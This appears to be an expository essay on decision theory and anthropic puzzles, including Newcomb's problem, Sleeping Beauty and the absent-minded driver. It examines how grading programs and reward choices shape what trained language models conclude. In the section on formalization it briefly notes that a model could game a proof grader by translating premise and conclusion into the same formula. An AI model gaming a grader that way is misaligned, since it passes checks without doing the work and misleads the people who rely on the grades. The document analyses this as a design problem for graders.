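A generator could produce thousands of such programs, and the checker would have an exact answer for every match. Those answers don't settle which program to submit, because a pair of FairBots and a pair of DefectBots are both equilibria. The game also doesn't count against CDT, because submitting a program that the other program will read has ordinary causal effects. A follower of CDT who expects to meet FairBot has good reason to submit FairBot.

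### Letting results decide

If we can't choose between the theories by calculation, perhaps we can by comparing their results. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box usually leave with $1,000,000, and people who take both usually leave with $1,000. Causal decision theorists reply that this comparison is unfair because the two-boxers had an empty box in front of them and got all the money they could by taking the other one too.

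One could instead let a learning algorithm find out for itself. In 2021 Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied algorithms that estimate the reward from each act and increasingly choose the act with the best estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box contains 10 units with probability $p$, where $p$ is the learner's own probability of taking one box. The other box contains 5. Taking one box earns $10p$ on average and taking two earns $10p + 5$. At every value of $p$, the learner finds that two boxes pay 5 more, so it lowers $p$. But its overall average is

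$$p(10p) + (1-p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,$$

which falls as $p$ falls. The learner ends up with 5 when it could have had 10.

Bell and colleagues proved that, in general, if such a learner explores enough and settles on a policy (a probability for each act), that policy must be ratifiable. This means that each act the policy uses is the best one given the policy. In Newcomb's problem, always taking one box earns the most but isn't ratifiable. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts which of two cities the agent will choose and waits there. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always picks whichever city currently looks better can't follow that policy, so it never settles.

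The paper's result depends on the predictor knowing $p$ but not which act the learner will take. If it predicted the act with 99% accuracy, taking one box would earn 990,000 dollars on average, and the same algorithm would learn to do it. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that their version is unusual but defend it as more realistic for AI systems, which can choose at random while someone with their source code knows the probabilities. According to *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021), formalizing Newcomb's problem in this way, or with a simulated copy of the agent, makes one-boxing clearly optimal. But "optimal" here means having the policy with the highest average reward. A causal decision theorist can agree that it would be good to have that policy and still take both boxes once they are filled.

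In an experiment with Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, this kind of training changed what the model said about decision theory. The experimenters trained it on 32 prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself, presented as stories about things like market stalls, with no mention of decision theory. They scored each answer by its average points against the other answers in its group. If 90% of the answers cooperate, a cooperator averages 0.8 points and a defector 1.8, so training favours defection. As defection spreads, the average score falls towards 0, although every answer would score 1 if all cooperated.

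Before training, Kimi mostly chose theories like FDT, as other models do. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT in all 100 attempts. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT when asked which decision theory is correct. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers changed from EDT to CDT and two changed from CDT to EDT. Nobody had given Kimi an argument for CDT, so this shift is not evidence for the theory.

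Some readers thought the falling scores were a sign that the algorithm was broken. Others replied that the training had worked as intended, because it improves each answer while treating the other copies as fixed. Rewarding the players' combined score would favour cooperation. The experimenters chose a very simple set-up to make the effect easy to observe, and they don't expect companies to train models on such obvious dilemmas.

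The designer of a grader that scores acts by their expected results must also choose between the evidential and causal formulas for expected utility. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that tries to maximize its score from an overseer. If the overseer counts the money after the agent has opened the boxes, the agent's own decision theory determines what it does. If the overseer sees only the act, it has to estimate the payoff. With the evidential formula, it gives 990,000 points for one box and 11,000 for two. Even an agent that follows CDT then takes one box, because its act causes its score. With the causal formula, both kinds of agent take two. So an expected-utility calculator that grades acts in Newcomb-like problems trains models to follow whichever theory its programmer used. Oesterheld notes that developers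 could leave such judgements to the overseer by making it score acts before it sees any results, but the scores would be less accurate.

Sjölander proposes an explicit measure of performance. Imagine a policy-maker who could get the whole population to follow a decision theory $d$, perhaps through education. The measure is the average utility that would result, $E(U(d))$. In Newcomb's problem, let $\Delta$ be the amount by which following CDT instead of EDT would raise the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. Then

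$$E(U(\text{CDT})) - E(U(\text{EDT})) = 1{,}000 - 1{,}000{,}000\,\Delta,$$

so CDT does better only if $\Delta$ is below 0.001. If the predictor can detect how people reason, $\Delta$ may be close to 1, and EDT wins by almost a million. If the predictor relies on age and education, which the policy doesn't change, $\Delta$ is 0 and CDT wins by 1,000.

Evidential and causal decision theorists can both object to this measure. It counts what adopting a theory would cause, while an evidential decision theorist might prefer to compare the people who already follow each theory. Even when $\Delta$ is 0, existing one-boxers may be much richer than two-boxers, because their age or education made the predictor expect one-boxing. A causal decision theorist can say that the best theory to teach may not be the one that identifies the rational act. CDT itself recommends becoming a one-boxer if doing so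 can still influence the prediction. Sjölander replies that philosophers often call one theory better than another without saying by what standard, and challenges critics to propose their own measure.

The same framework favours a new theory, which Sjölander calls personal decision theory. Its followers maximize their own utility, whereas followers of CDT, as he defines it, go by the average effect of an act in the population. If 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% would not, everyone who follows CDT smokes and only 60% get the better result, while everyone who follows personal decision theory gets it. But the proof assumes that followers of personal decision theory know exactly how each act would turn out for them, while followers of CDT need to know only the averages. Sjölander defends this assumption by arguing that people probably think most carefully about whatever their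 own theory requires them to know. Even so, much of the new theory's advantage comes from its followers having better information.

Neal avoids a general measure and asks how a predictor could actually work. A feasible one would sort people into categories, such as college graduates with high blood pressure, and use records of what each category usually chose. With such a predictor, Neal thinks it is clear that people should take both boxes. A nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate each person's thoughts. If a simulated person is conscious, someone deciding between the boxes can't tell whether they are the real participant or the simulation. Suppose they think each is equally likely and care only about the real participant's money. If they are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put a million in the real box. If they are the real participant, it costs them 1,000.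 On the causal calculation, taking one box is therefore better by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1{,}000{,}000) - \tfrac{1}{2}(1{,}000) = 499{,}500.$$

Neal concludes that CDT gives the right answer in every version. He believes the debate has lasted 57 years because people discussed the problem too abstractly for common sense to help. Concrete details do help to separate cases that the original story treats as one. But supporters of EDT may not share Neal's intuition about the feasible predictor, and his treatment of the nearly perfect one relies on the contested view that an accurate simulation of a person's thinking would have experiences. His credence of one half about who one is also needs a defence, because philosophers disagree about how to assign such credences even in simple cases like the Sleeping Beauty problem.

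## How scoring rules determine the answers to anthropic puzzles

Neal's contestant may be a real person or a simulation of one, and can't tell which. Philosophers call a belief self-locating if it is about who or where you are, or what time it is, and they call puzzles that depend on such beliefs anthropic. A program can calculate the credences that a given rule assigns in these puzzles. It can also simulate a puzzle thousands of times and score each answer by how close it comes to the truth. Which answer scores best depends on how the program adds up the scores, so the simulation alone can't show which rule is right.

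### Sleeping Beauty

*Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) introduced philosophers to the standard example. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her briefly on Monday, and if the coin landed tails, they wake her again on Tuesday. A drug makes her forget each waking afterward, so every waking seems the same to her. She knows all of this in advance. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

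She could be in one of three situations: heads and Monday ($H_1$), tails and Monday ($T_1$), or tails and Tuesday ($T_2$). Elga argues that each deserves a credence of 1/3:

1. Suppose Beauty learned that the coin landed tails. Monday and Tuesday would seem exactly alike to her, so she should find them equally likely. Therefore $P(T_1) = P(T_2)$.
2. The researchers don't need the result until Monday night. Tossing the coin then, and not on Sunday, should make no difference to her credence.
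3. Suppose she learned that it was Monday. Her credence in heads would then be her credence that a fair coin, still to be tossed, will land heads, which is 1/2. Therefore $P(H_1) = P(T_1)$.
4. The three credences are equal and add up to 1, so $P(H_1) = 1/3$.

David Lewis replied in 2001 that the answer is 1/2:

1. On Sunday, Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2.
2. Only new and relevant evidence should change a credence.
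3. Beauty always knew that she would wake at least once, so waking tells her nothing new about the coin.
4. Her credence in heads is therefore still 1/2.

Lewis agreed with Elga that $P(T_1) = P(T_2)$, which makes each of them 1/4. If someone then tells Beauty that it is Monday, she rules out $T_2$, and her credence in heads rises to

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1/4} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

So she is fairly confident that a fair coin will land heads, even if nobody has tossed it yet. Elga's answer is also odd, because on Sunday Beauty has a credence of 1/2 and already knows that it will be 1/3 on Monday, although she will learn nothing unexpected in between. Elga accepts this and explains that, once she wakes, what day it is becomes relevant to how the coin landed.

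Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, describes the Sleeping Beauty dispute as a clash between three intuitions: that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 when she wakes, that it should also be 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday, and that she should update on that information in the usual way. A program can confirm that the three are jointly inconsistent. Thirders reject the first, Lewis rejected the second, and double halfers reject the third.

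Many thirders also deny that waking tells Beauty nothing. Walleghem (2024), in *Stunned by Sleeping Beauty*, supposes that each waking lasts an hour. Of the 48 hours of Monday and Tuesday, Beauty is awake for one if the coin landed heads and for two if it landed tails. Then

$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{awake}) = \frac{\frac12 \cdot \frac{1}{48}}{\frac12 \cdot \frac{1}{48} + \frac12 \cdot \frac{2}{48}} = \frac13.$$

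A prince who walks into the laboratory without knowing what day it is should reason like this, because he might have found Beauty asleep. A halfer can reply that the same reasoning doesn't apply to Beauty, since she could not have found herself asleep.

*A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans, 2026) avoids this reply by giving Beauty a lucid dream (she knows she is dreaming) early on both mornings. She has the dream however the coin lands, so her credence in heads while dreaming is 1/2. But she can't tell which day it is, and part of that 1/2 is her credence that the coin landed heads and it is Tuesday. When the researchers wake her, she rules this out, and her credence in heads falls below 1/2. If she considered all four combinations of coin and day equally likely, it falls to 1/3. Halfers can insist that the original Beauty doesn't dream. They then have to explain why a dream with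 no information about the coin would matter, since a dreamless Beauty can work out what she would have believed if she had dreamt.

### Two rules for counting observers

Armstrong states the two rules that most people use to extend these answers to other puzzles. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an observer keeps the probability of each possible world unchanged, then reasons as if they were a random choice from the observers in that world. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), they reason as if they were a random choice from all the observers who might exist, which raises the probability of worlds with more observers. In Beauty's case, each waking counts as an observer.

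| Beauty's credence | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails and Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails and Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads, once she learns it is Monday | 2/3 | 1/2 |

If the coin lands heads with probability $h$ and Beauty wakes $n$ times after tails, her credence in heads on waking is $h$ under SSA and

$$\frac{h}{h + n(1-h)}$$

under SIA. With two wakings and a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time, SIA gives 1/7. A generator could produce any number of such exercises, provided that each one names the rule.

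The word "halfer" is not precise enough, because different forms of halfing can give different credences. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, discusses a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem in which a second fair coin decides whether Beauty sees red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday or the reverse. When she wakes and sees red, one common form of halfing only removes the worlds where she never sees red. Three equally likely worlds remain, and the first coin landed heads in one of them, so her credence in heads drops to 1/3 because of an irrelevant colour. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), it stays at 1/2, since a random waking in either of the tails worlds has a 50% chance of being the red one.

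Each rule has a consequence that most people find hard to accept. SSA leads to the Doomsday argument. Suppose you are about the 100 billionth human, and you initially think it equally likely that there will be 200 billion humans in total or 200 trillion. A random human has a 1 in 200 billion chance of having your birth rank if the total is small, and a 1 in 200 trillion chance if it is large. You should then be 99.9% confident that humanity will end fairly soon, even though you haven't examined any specific danger. SIA avoids this conclusion because it gives the larger total a thousand times as much weight to begin with, which cancels the effect of your birth rank. SSA also needs a reference class, the group from which an observer counts as a random choice, and it is unclear whether that group should include, for example, Neanderthals.

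Nick Bostrom illustrated a problem with SIA in a thought experiment about a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists are preparing an experiment to decide between two equally good theories, one on which the universe has a trillion observers and one on which it has a trillion trillion trillion. A philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because SIA already favours the larger universe by a trillion trillion to one. Even if the experiment favoured the smaller universe by a trillion to one, the philosopher would still be almost certain of the larger.

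### What the program adds up

A scoring rule gives a credence a penalty that depends on what turns out to be true. Under the squared-error rule, an answer of $x$ for heads receives a penalty of $(1-x)^2$ if the coin landed heads and $x^2$ if it landed tails. For an ordinary coin that lands heads with probability $h$, the expected penalty is smallest when $x = h$, so a forecaster gains nothing by reporting a different number. This makes the rule an obvious choice for a verifiable reward.

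With Beauty, the program has to combine two penalties whenever the coin lands tails. If it adds them, the expected penalty is

$$\tfrac12(1-x)^2 + \tfrac12(x^2 + x^2) = \tfrac12(1-x)^2 + x^2.$$

The slope of this is $3x - 1$, so the penalty is smallest at $x = 1/3$. If the program instead averages the penalties within each experiment, the expected penalty is

$$\tfrac12(1-x)^2 + \tfrac12 \cdot \frac{x^2 + x^2}{2} = \tfrac12(1-x)^2 + \tfrac12 x^2,$$

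with a slope of $2x - 1$ and a minimum at $x = 1/2$.

| Beauty's answer | Expected penalty, added | Expected penalty, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 1/2 | 0.375 | 0.250 |

Suppose a developer simulates 1,000 experiments, 500 with heads and 500 with tails, for a total of 1,500 wakings. A program that scores the model at every waking will train it to output 1/3 as the probability of heads. A program that scores one randomly chosen waking from each experiment will train it to output 1/2. Both programs work correctly, and the developer's choice of what to score determines the answer.

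Brian Kierland and Bradley Monton compared adding and averaging in 2005, and philosophers still disagree about which is appropriate. Wolfgang Schwarz defended a form of averaging in 2025. In his version, Beauty decides on Sunday how she will form her next credences and averages their accuracy over every occasion when that decision takes effect. Ackermans shows that the result depends on when the researchers give her the drug. If they make her forget Monday even after heads, she will wake on Wednesday with only Sunday's memories, so Wednesday counts as another occasion.

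| Researchers erase her memory | Occasions after heads | Occasions after tails | Credence in heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Monday night, only after tails | Monday | Monday, Tuesday | 1/2 |
| On Monday night, whatever the coin | Monday, Wednesday | Monday, Tuesday | 1/3 |
| After every waking | Monday, Wednesday | Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday | 3/7 |

In the last case, Monday has half the weight after heads, and Monday and Tuesday have a third each after tails. With a fair coin, these weights become 1/4, 1/6 and 1/6, so heads gets 3/7 of the total. But Beauty will know on Wednesday that it is Wednesday, so it is hard to see why that day should affect what she believes on Monday. Ackermans improves the rule by averaging only over occasions that Beauty can't tell apart. This gives 1/2 in all three cases, but 1/3 if she has lucid dreams. He suspects that someone making plans on Sunday should add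 the scores rather than average them, since she has no obvious reason to care less about being right on a given day when there are more such days.

Elga also mentions a quicker argument for 1/3. If researchers repeat the experiment many times, about a third of all the wakings will follow heads. Tarłowski (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and Markov Chains*, objects that the wakings are not independent trials, since a Tuesday can never follow a Tuesday. The probability that the $n$th waking in the series follows heads is

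$$\frac13 + \frac{(-1)^{n+1}}{3 \cdot 2^n},$$

which is 1/2 for the first waking, 1/4 for the second and 3/8 for the third, and gets ever closer to 1/3. The long-run figure would be the same however the series began, so Tarłowski concludes that it doesn't tell us what to believe in a single experiment. This is a fair criticism of the quick argument, but Elga's main argument doesn't mention repetition.

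Perhaps the two camps are answering different questions. Piva and Ruffolo (2024), in *Revisiting the Sleeping Beauty problem*, derive both answers within one mathematical framework. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) describes a proposal by Berry Groisman, who distinguishes Beauty's credence that the coin lands heads from her credence that this waking follows heads. A developer could remove the ambiguity by asking only one of these questions. But Beauty knows that the two statements are either both true or both false, so it is strange for her to give them different credences at the same moment.

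### Betting on the coin

Some philosophers try to settle the matter with betting arguments. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Christopher Hitchcock published one against halfers in 2004. In his version, Beauty can bet on tails on Sunday and on heads each time she wakes.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | −15 | +15 |
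| Monday's bet | +10 | −10 |
| Tuesday's bet | No bet | −10 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

A halfer considers all these bets fair and would accept them for a tiny bonus, but a thirder refuses the bets offered on waking, since each has an expected value of $\tfrac13(10) - \tfrac23(10) \approx -3.3$.

As Conitzer explains, Kai Draper and Joel Pust pointed out that this works only against halfers who follow causal decision theory. Under evidential decision theory, accepting a bet on one waking is evidence that Beauty also accepts it on the other. An evidential halfer therefore values the bet at $\tfrac12(10) - \tfrac12(20) = -5$ and refuses it. An agent's decision depends on how much weight it gives to the amount at stake after heads and after tails.

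| Agent | Weight on heads | Weight on tails | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 to 1 |
| Causal thirder | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 to 2 |
| Evidential halfer | 1/2 | 2 × 1/2 | 1 to 2 |
| Evidential thirder | 1/3 | 2 × 2/3 | 1 to 4 |

Someone planning on Sunday would use a ratio of 1 to 2, because Beauty will make the bet twice after tails. Causal thirders and evidential halfers agree with that plan, and Briggs proved in 2010 that neither is vulnerable to a Dutch book in Sleeping Beauty or in a range of similar puzzles. Evidential thirders count the second waking twice. Suppose one of them is offered a Sunday bet that wins 25 on heads and loses 25 on tails, and a bet on each waking that loses 30 on heads and wins 10 on tails. On waking, the second bet seems to be worth $\tfrac23(20) - \tfrac13(30) \approx 3.3$, so the agent accepts it and loses 5 across all the bets however the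 coin lands.

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking. Conitzer drops this assumption and finds a Dutch book against evidential decision theorists of both kinds. In this version, Beauty always wakes twice. One coin makes Monday's room white or black, and another makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. On Sunday, she can make a bet that wins 22 if the second coin gives grey and loses 20 if it gives the opposite colour. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can make another bet that wins 9 if the second coin gives the opposite colour and loses 24 if it gives grey.

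When she wakes in a white room, halfers and thirders agree that three possibilities are equally likely: it is Monday and grey comes next, it is Monday and black comes next, or it is Tuesday and she has already been in a black room. A causal decision theorist values the bet at $\tfrac23(9) - \tfrac13(24) = -2$ and refuses. An evidential decision theorist treats accepting as evidence that she also accepts in the black room, so she values the bet at $\tfrac23(18) - \tfrac13(24) = 4$ and accepts. She also accepts in a black room, so with Sunday's bet included she always loses 2. In Conitzer's view, her mistake is that she counts her winnings in black rooms but not her losses there, because seeing white rules out the case where black comes first and grey second.

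Only causal thirders have survived so far, and Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proves a more general result in their favour. A game is additive if each of Beauty's acts changes the payout by an amount that doesn't depend on her acts at other wakings. In any such game, a causal thirder gets the highest expected total, while a causal halfer sometimes doesn't. But the theorem defines success as a total over all wakings, which is close to what the program did when it added the penalties. A halfer can reply that Beauty, once awake, should follow her present beliefs and not the plan that looked best on Sunday.

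Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, objects that sensible gamblers don't maximize expected winnings in the first place. If Beauty can stake any fraction of her money at even odds, she maximizes her expected wealth by betting everything on tails every time, and half the time she ends up with nothing. Abramowitz proposes that she maximize long-run growth, as if the experiment were repeated and she kept her money from one round to the next. If she stakes a fraction $b$ on tails at each waking, heads multiplies her wealth by $1-b$ and tails by $(1+b)^2$. The growth rate is

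$$\tfrac12 \log(1-b) + \log(1+b),$$

which is highest at $b = 1/3$. A thirder deciding on waking would maximize $\tfrac13\log(1-b) + \tfrac23\log(1+b)$, which is two thirds of the same expression, and so would choose the same stake. A halfer who considers only the present waking would stake nothing, and Abramowitz constructs a Dutch book against her in which every single bet promises growth.

This is better advice about how much to bet, but it adds little to the case for 1/3. The logarithm of Beauty's wealth is a sum over her wakings, so the game is additive in Conitzer's sense. An evidential halfer who takes both tails bets into account would also stake a third of her money.

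Conitzer warns against judging credences by payouts. One of his games has no coin. Beauty wakes on three days and presses Left or Right each time. She gets \$200 if she never presses Right, \$300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and \$100 if she presses it three times. Suppose she is sure that her presses on the other two days match each other. Pressing Right today then raises her payout from \$200 to \$300 if the other two are Left, and from nothing to \$100 if they are Right. A causal decision theorist therefore presses Right every time and gets \$100, although always pressing Left would have earned \$200.

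Suppose a coin leads to this game 99% of the time, and otherwise to one that pays \$100 for each press of Left. A Beauty who swaps the two probabilities will always press Left and earn \$201 on average. One who has them right will always press Right and earn \$99. A grader that rewarded credences by the money they earned would therefore train models to believe something plainly false.

### The absent-minded driver

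In 1997 Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published a puzzle about a driver who passes two identical exits on the way home and can't remember, at either one, whether it is the first. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who always continues gets 1. It is better to choose at random. If the driver continues with probability $p$ at each exit, the expected value is

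$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

This is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it equals 4/3. A program could easily grade this answer, since grading it doesn't require taking a position on self-locating beliefs.

The difficulty begins when the driver reaches an exit and thinks again. Someone following this plan always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so a thirder would give a credence of 3/5 to being at the first. If the driver now chooses a new $p$ for both exits while keeping that credence fixed, the expected value is

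$$\tfrac35(4p - 3p^2) + \tfrac25(4 - 3p),$$

which is highest at $p = 1/3$. The driver would abandon the plan on reaching an exit, although nothing unexpected has happened.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied that the driver controls only what happens at the present exit. Let $q$ be the probability of continuing here, with the other exit fixed at 2/3. Continuing from the first exit is then worth $\tfrac13(4) + \tfrac23(1) = 2$, and the expected value is

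$$\tfrac35(2q) + \tfrac25(4 - 3q) = \tfrac85.$$

Since $q$ has dropped out, the driver has no reason to depart from the plan. An evidential halfer chooses the same plan for a different reason. Reaching an exit doesn't change the probability this driver assigns to any complete journey under a given plan, so the expected value is still $4p - 3p^2$.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) credits Piccione and Rubinstein with the general result that the best advance plan is compatible with causal decision theory and thirder credences whenever other choices depend on the agent's choice only through exact copies. But at $p = 2/3$, the causal driver considers every act equally good, so the theory permits the plan without giving a positive reason to follow it.

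Cooper and colleagues apply the idea to predictors in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is certain to simulate the contestant once, halfers and thirders both accept Neal's credence of one half in being the simulation. They disagree about a predictor with 75% accuracy who tosses a coin, simulates the contestant on tails, and fills the opaque box at random on heads. A halfer then has a credence of 1/4 in being the simulation and a thirder 1/3. With a million dollars at stake, both take one box. But suppose the opaque box may hold \$2,500 and the transparent one holds \$1,000. In advance, one box is worth \$1,875 and two are worth \$1,625. For a causal thirder, taking one box is better by

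$$\tfrac13(2{,}500) - \tfrac23(1{,}000) \approx 167,$$

while for a causal halfer it is worse by 125. Cooper and colleagues extend the method to many cases without literal simulations, but they also show that it can fail if another agent's behaviour changes abruptly in response to a small change in one's own policy.

### Replacing credences with decisions

Armstrong thinks that probability is the wrong tool for these puzzles and that people should ask only what to do. His anthropic decision theory uses the ordinary probability of the coin, the agent's preferences, and the fact that identical agents in identical situations will decide alike. Suppose that Beauty can buy a coupon each time she wakes, at a price of $x$ pounds, and that it pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she wants to maximize the total gain of all her waking selves, buying is worth

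$$\tfrac12(-x) + \tfrac12 \cdot 2(1-x) = 1 - \tfrac32 x,$$

so she should pay up to 67 pence. If she treats her waking selves as separate people and wants to maximize their average gain, buying is worth

$$\tfrac12(-x) + \tfrac12(1-x) = \tfrac12 - x,$$

and she should pay no more than 50 pence. She behaves like a thirder in one case and like a halfer in the other. The choice between adding and averaging is still there, but it now expresses what she cares about, and a question can simply state that.

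The theory also makes the two unwelcome consequences less strange. Suppose the smaller universe contains one presumptuous philosopher and the larger one a trillion trillion. If the philosophers are selfish, each should bet at even odds. If they care about the total winnings of all the philosophers, odds of a trillion trillion to one on the larger universe are reasonable, because that many philosophers would win if it were the real one.

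For the Doomsday argument, Armstrong considers someone who cares about average welfare. One coupon pays £1 if humanity survives an event, and another pays £1 if an unrelated coin lands heads. Survival and heads each have a probability of one half, and the total number of humans will be a trillion if humanity survives and 100 billion if it doesn't. The second coupon is worth 5.5 times as much to this person as the first, because a pound raises the average more when there are fewer people. This peculiar preference makes the person seem to expect doom, even though they give survival a probability of one half.

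Armstrong's theory faces several objections, some of which he raises himself. A causal decision theorist can object that treating identical agents' choices as linked assumes something like evidential decision theory from the start. Armstrong answers that even causal decision theorists would want their future copies to reason this way. Agents who are not identical may disagree about how to divide the gains from cooperating, and the theory assumes they have already settled this.

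Armstrong's theory also doesn't specify what Beauty should believe. Elga asked about her degree of belief, and he notes that his argument doesn't depend on betting. A Beauty with no money at stake can still wonder how the coin landed. Conitzer imagines a Beauty who receives chocolate immediately after each choice and cares only about the present moment. Her choices would reveal her credence directly, because there is nothing to add or average across days. He doubts that such a restricted case could teach us more than the original puzzle. Nor would the theory give a selfish Beauty a single price. She should pay up to 67 pence for the coupon if she identifies with one particular body, but only 50 if she identifies with whichever copy exists after heads.

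## Translating prose arguments into formulas

The Sleeping Beauty problem specifies a fair coin and a fixed schedule, so a programmer can turn it into a calculation with little interpretation. Most philosophical arguments are written in ordinary prose, but provers and proof assistants work only on formulas. A person or a language model therefore has to formalize an argument, which means translating it into formulas, before a program can grade it. A formalization is faithful if it keeps the meaning of the original; otherwise the program grades a different argument.

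### Good arguments that look bad, and the reverse

Logicians traditionally credit Augustus De Morgan with this argument:

1. Every horse is an animal.
2. Therefore, every head of a horse is a head of an animal.

Write $Hx$ for "$x$ is a horse" and $Ax$ for "$x$ is an animal". The premise is then $\forall x(Hx \to Ax)$. One plausible translation of the conclusion uses $Fx$ for "$x$ is a head of a horse" and $Gx$ for "$x$ is a head of an animal":

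$$\forall x(Fx \to Gx).$$

This makes the argument invalid. A countermodel needs only one object, which has $F$, lacks $G$ and is not a horse. Another translation uses $Kxy$ for "$x$ is a head of $y$":

$$\forall x\bigl(\exists y(Hy \land Kxy) \to \exists y(Ay \land Kxy)\bigr).$$

Now the argument is valid. If $x$ is a head of some horse $y$, then $y$ is an animal by the premise, so $x$ is a head of an animal.

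Brun (2023), in *Logical Forms*, treats both translations as legitimate. But the shorter one makes "horse" part of $F$, so a prover can't connect it with the $H$ in the premise. A grader given only this version would mark a valid argument as invalid.

The opposite error can be worse for training, because it rewards a bad argument. Suppose the temperature is ninety and the temperature is rising. With $t$ for the temperature, $n$ for ninety and $R$ for "is rising", the obvious translation is $t = n$ and $R(t)$. These imply $R(n)$, the absurd conclusion that ninety is rising. The logician Richard Montague avoided this in a 1973 paper on English grammar by treating the temperature as something whose value can vary from moment to moment. "The temperature is ninety" then means only that the two values are equal now, while "is rising" applies to the whole series of values. In *Formalizing Formal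 Semantics*, Chatzikyriakidis and Talman (2026) used Rocq to check a countermodel to the argument, in which the temperature has value $a$ at one moment and $b$ at the next, while ninety has value $a$ at both.

### Criteria for a faithful formalization

One of the two tests Brun describes for a translation compares truth conditions, the situations in which a sentence is true. For example, someone might translate "Beth was amused, because Alf ate asparagus ice cream" as $p \land q$, with $p$ for "Beth was amused" and $q$ for "Alf ate asparagus ice cream". If Alf ate the ice cream but Beth was amused by something else, the formula is true and the sentence is false, so the translation fails.

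The other test is to check which arguments the formula makes valid. If the translation is $p \land q$, then "Beth was amused because Alf ate asparagus ice cream" follows from "Beth was amused" and "Alf ate asparagus ice cream". That inference is plainly bad, so the translation fails this test too.

Jaroslav Peregrin and Vladimír Svoboda prefer the test by arguments, a position they defended in *Criteria for logical formalization* (2013). Reinmuth (2020), in *Holistic Inferential Criteria of Adequate Formalization*, sets out three of their principles:

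- Reliability: a formula is adequate only if the arguments it makes valid are intuitively correct.
- Ambitiousness: a formula is better the more correct arguments it makes valid.
- Transparency: other things being equal, a formula is better the more its structure resembles the grammar of the sentence.

Both translations of De Morgan's conclusion seem reliable, but the longer one is more ambitious. In a later paper, *Establishing Logical Forms*, Peregrin and Svoboda (2023) deny that a sentence has a hidden logical form to be discovered. They argue that the right form depends on the surrounding text and the purpose of the analysis. If they are correct, a developer can't expect to write one reference translation per sentence and mark every other translation wrong.

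The first two principles could still become an automatic test. A developer would collect arguments that contain a given sentence, ask people which are correct, and reject any formula that makes an incorrect argument valid. Reinmuth points out that any such test covers only a sample of the endlessly many arguments in which a sentence occurs, and that it requires formulas already fixed for the other sentences in each argument. A mistake in one of those formulas can make the test reject a good translation. Peregrin, Svoboda and Brun accept these difficulties and propose starting with formulas that seem right and revising them as problems appear. Judging transparency can also be circular if the grammar used to judge the formula comes from the logic itself.

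A more serious weakness is that both of Brun's tests accept any formula equivalent to a correct one. In one of Brun's examples, "All tigers are stripy" is equivalent to "There are no tigers without stripes". A model asked to prove this could translate both sentences with the same formula and derive it from itself. Brun also considers the argument "Alf is a bachelor, so Alf is not a carrot". Since no bachelor is a carrot, "Alf is a bachelor and not a carrot" has the same truth conditions as the premise. With $p$ for "Alf is a bachelor" and $q$ for "Alf is a carrot", the argument becomes

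$$p \land \neg q, \quad \text{therefore} \quad \neg q.$$

The conclusion is now part of the premise, and neither test objects.

Brun therefore adds a rule about how translations relate to each other. One formula refines another if it results from replacing simple symbols with more detailed expressions, as the longer version of De Morgan's conclusion replaces $Fx$ with $\exists y(Hy \land Kxy)$. Any two adequate translations of a sentence must be mere variants in notation, or one must refine the other, or some third adequate translation must refine both. This excludes

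$$\forall x \forall y(Hy \land Kxy \to Ay \land Kxy)$$

if the short version is adequate. The excluded formula differs from the good one only in bizarre cases, such as a horse that isn't an animal but shares its head with one that is, so comparing truth conditions is unlikely to expose it. The rule doesn't always pick a winner, however. Reinmuth notes that an equivalent formula with a different layout does refine the short version. Brun's rule then implies that it and the good translation can't both be adequate, but not which one to reject.

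### Why a failed translation doesn't refute an argument

Another of Brun's examples looks like a textbook fallacy:

1. If all tigers are stripy, there are no tigers without stripes.
2. There are no tigers without stripes.
3. Therefore, all tigers are stripy.

This argument is valid because its second premise is equivalent to its conclusion. Translating each statement as a single letter loses that equivalence and gives $p \to q$ and $q$, therefore $p$, which is the invalid form called affirming the consequent. A translation that includes "all" and "not" makes the equivalence clear.

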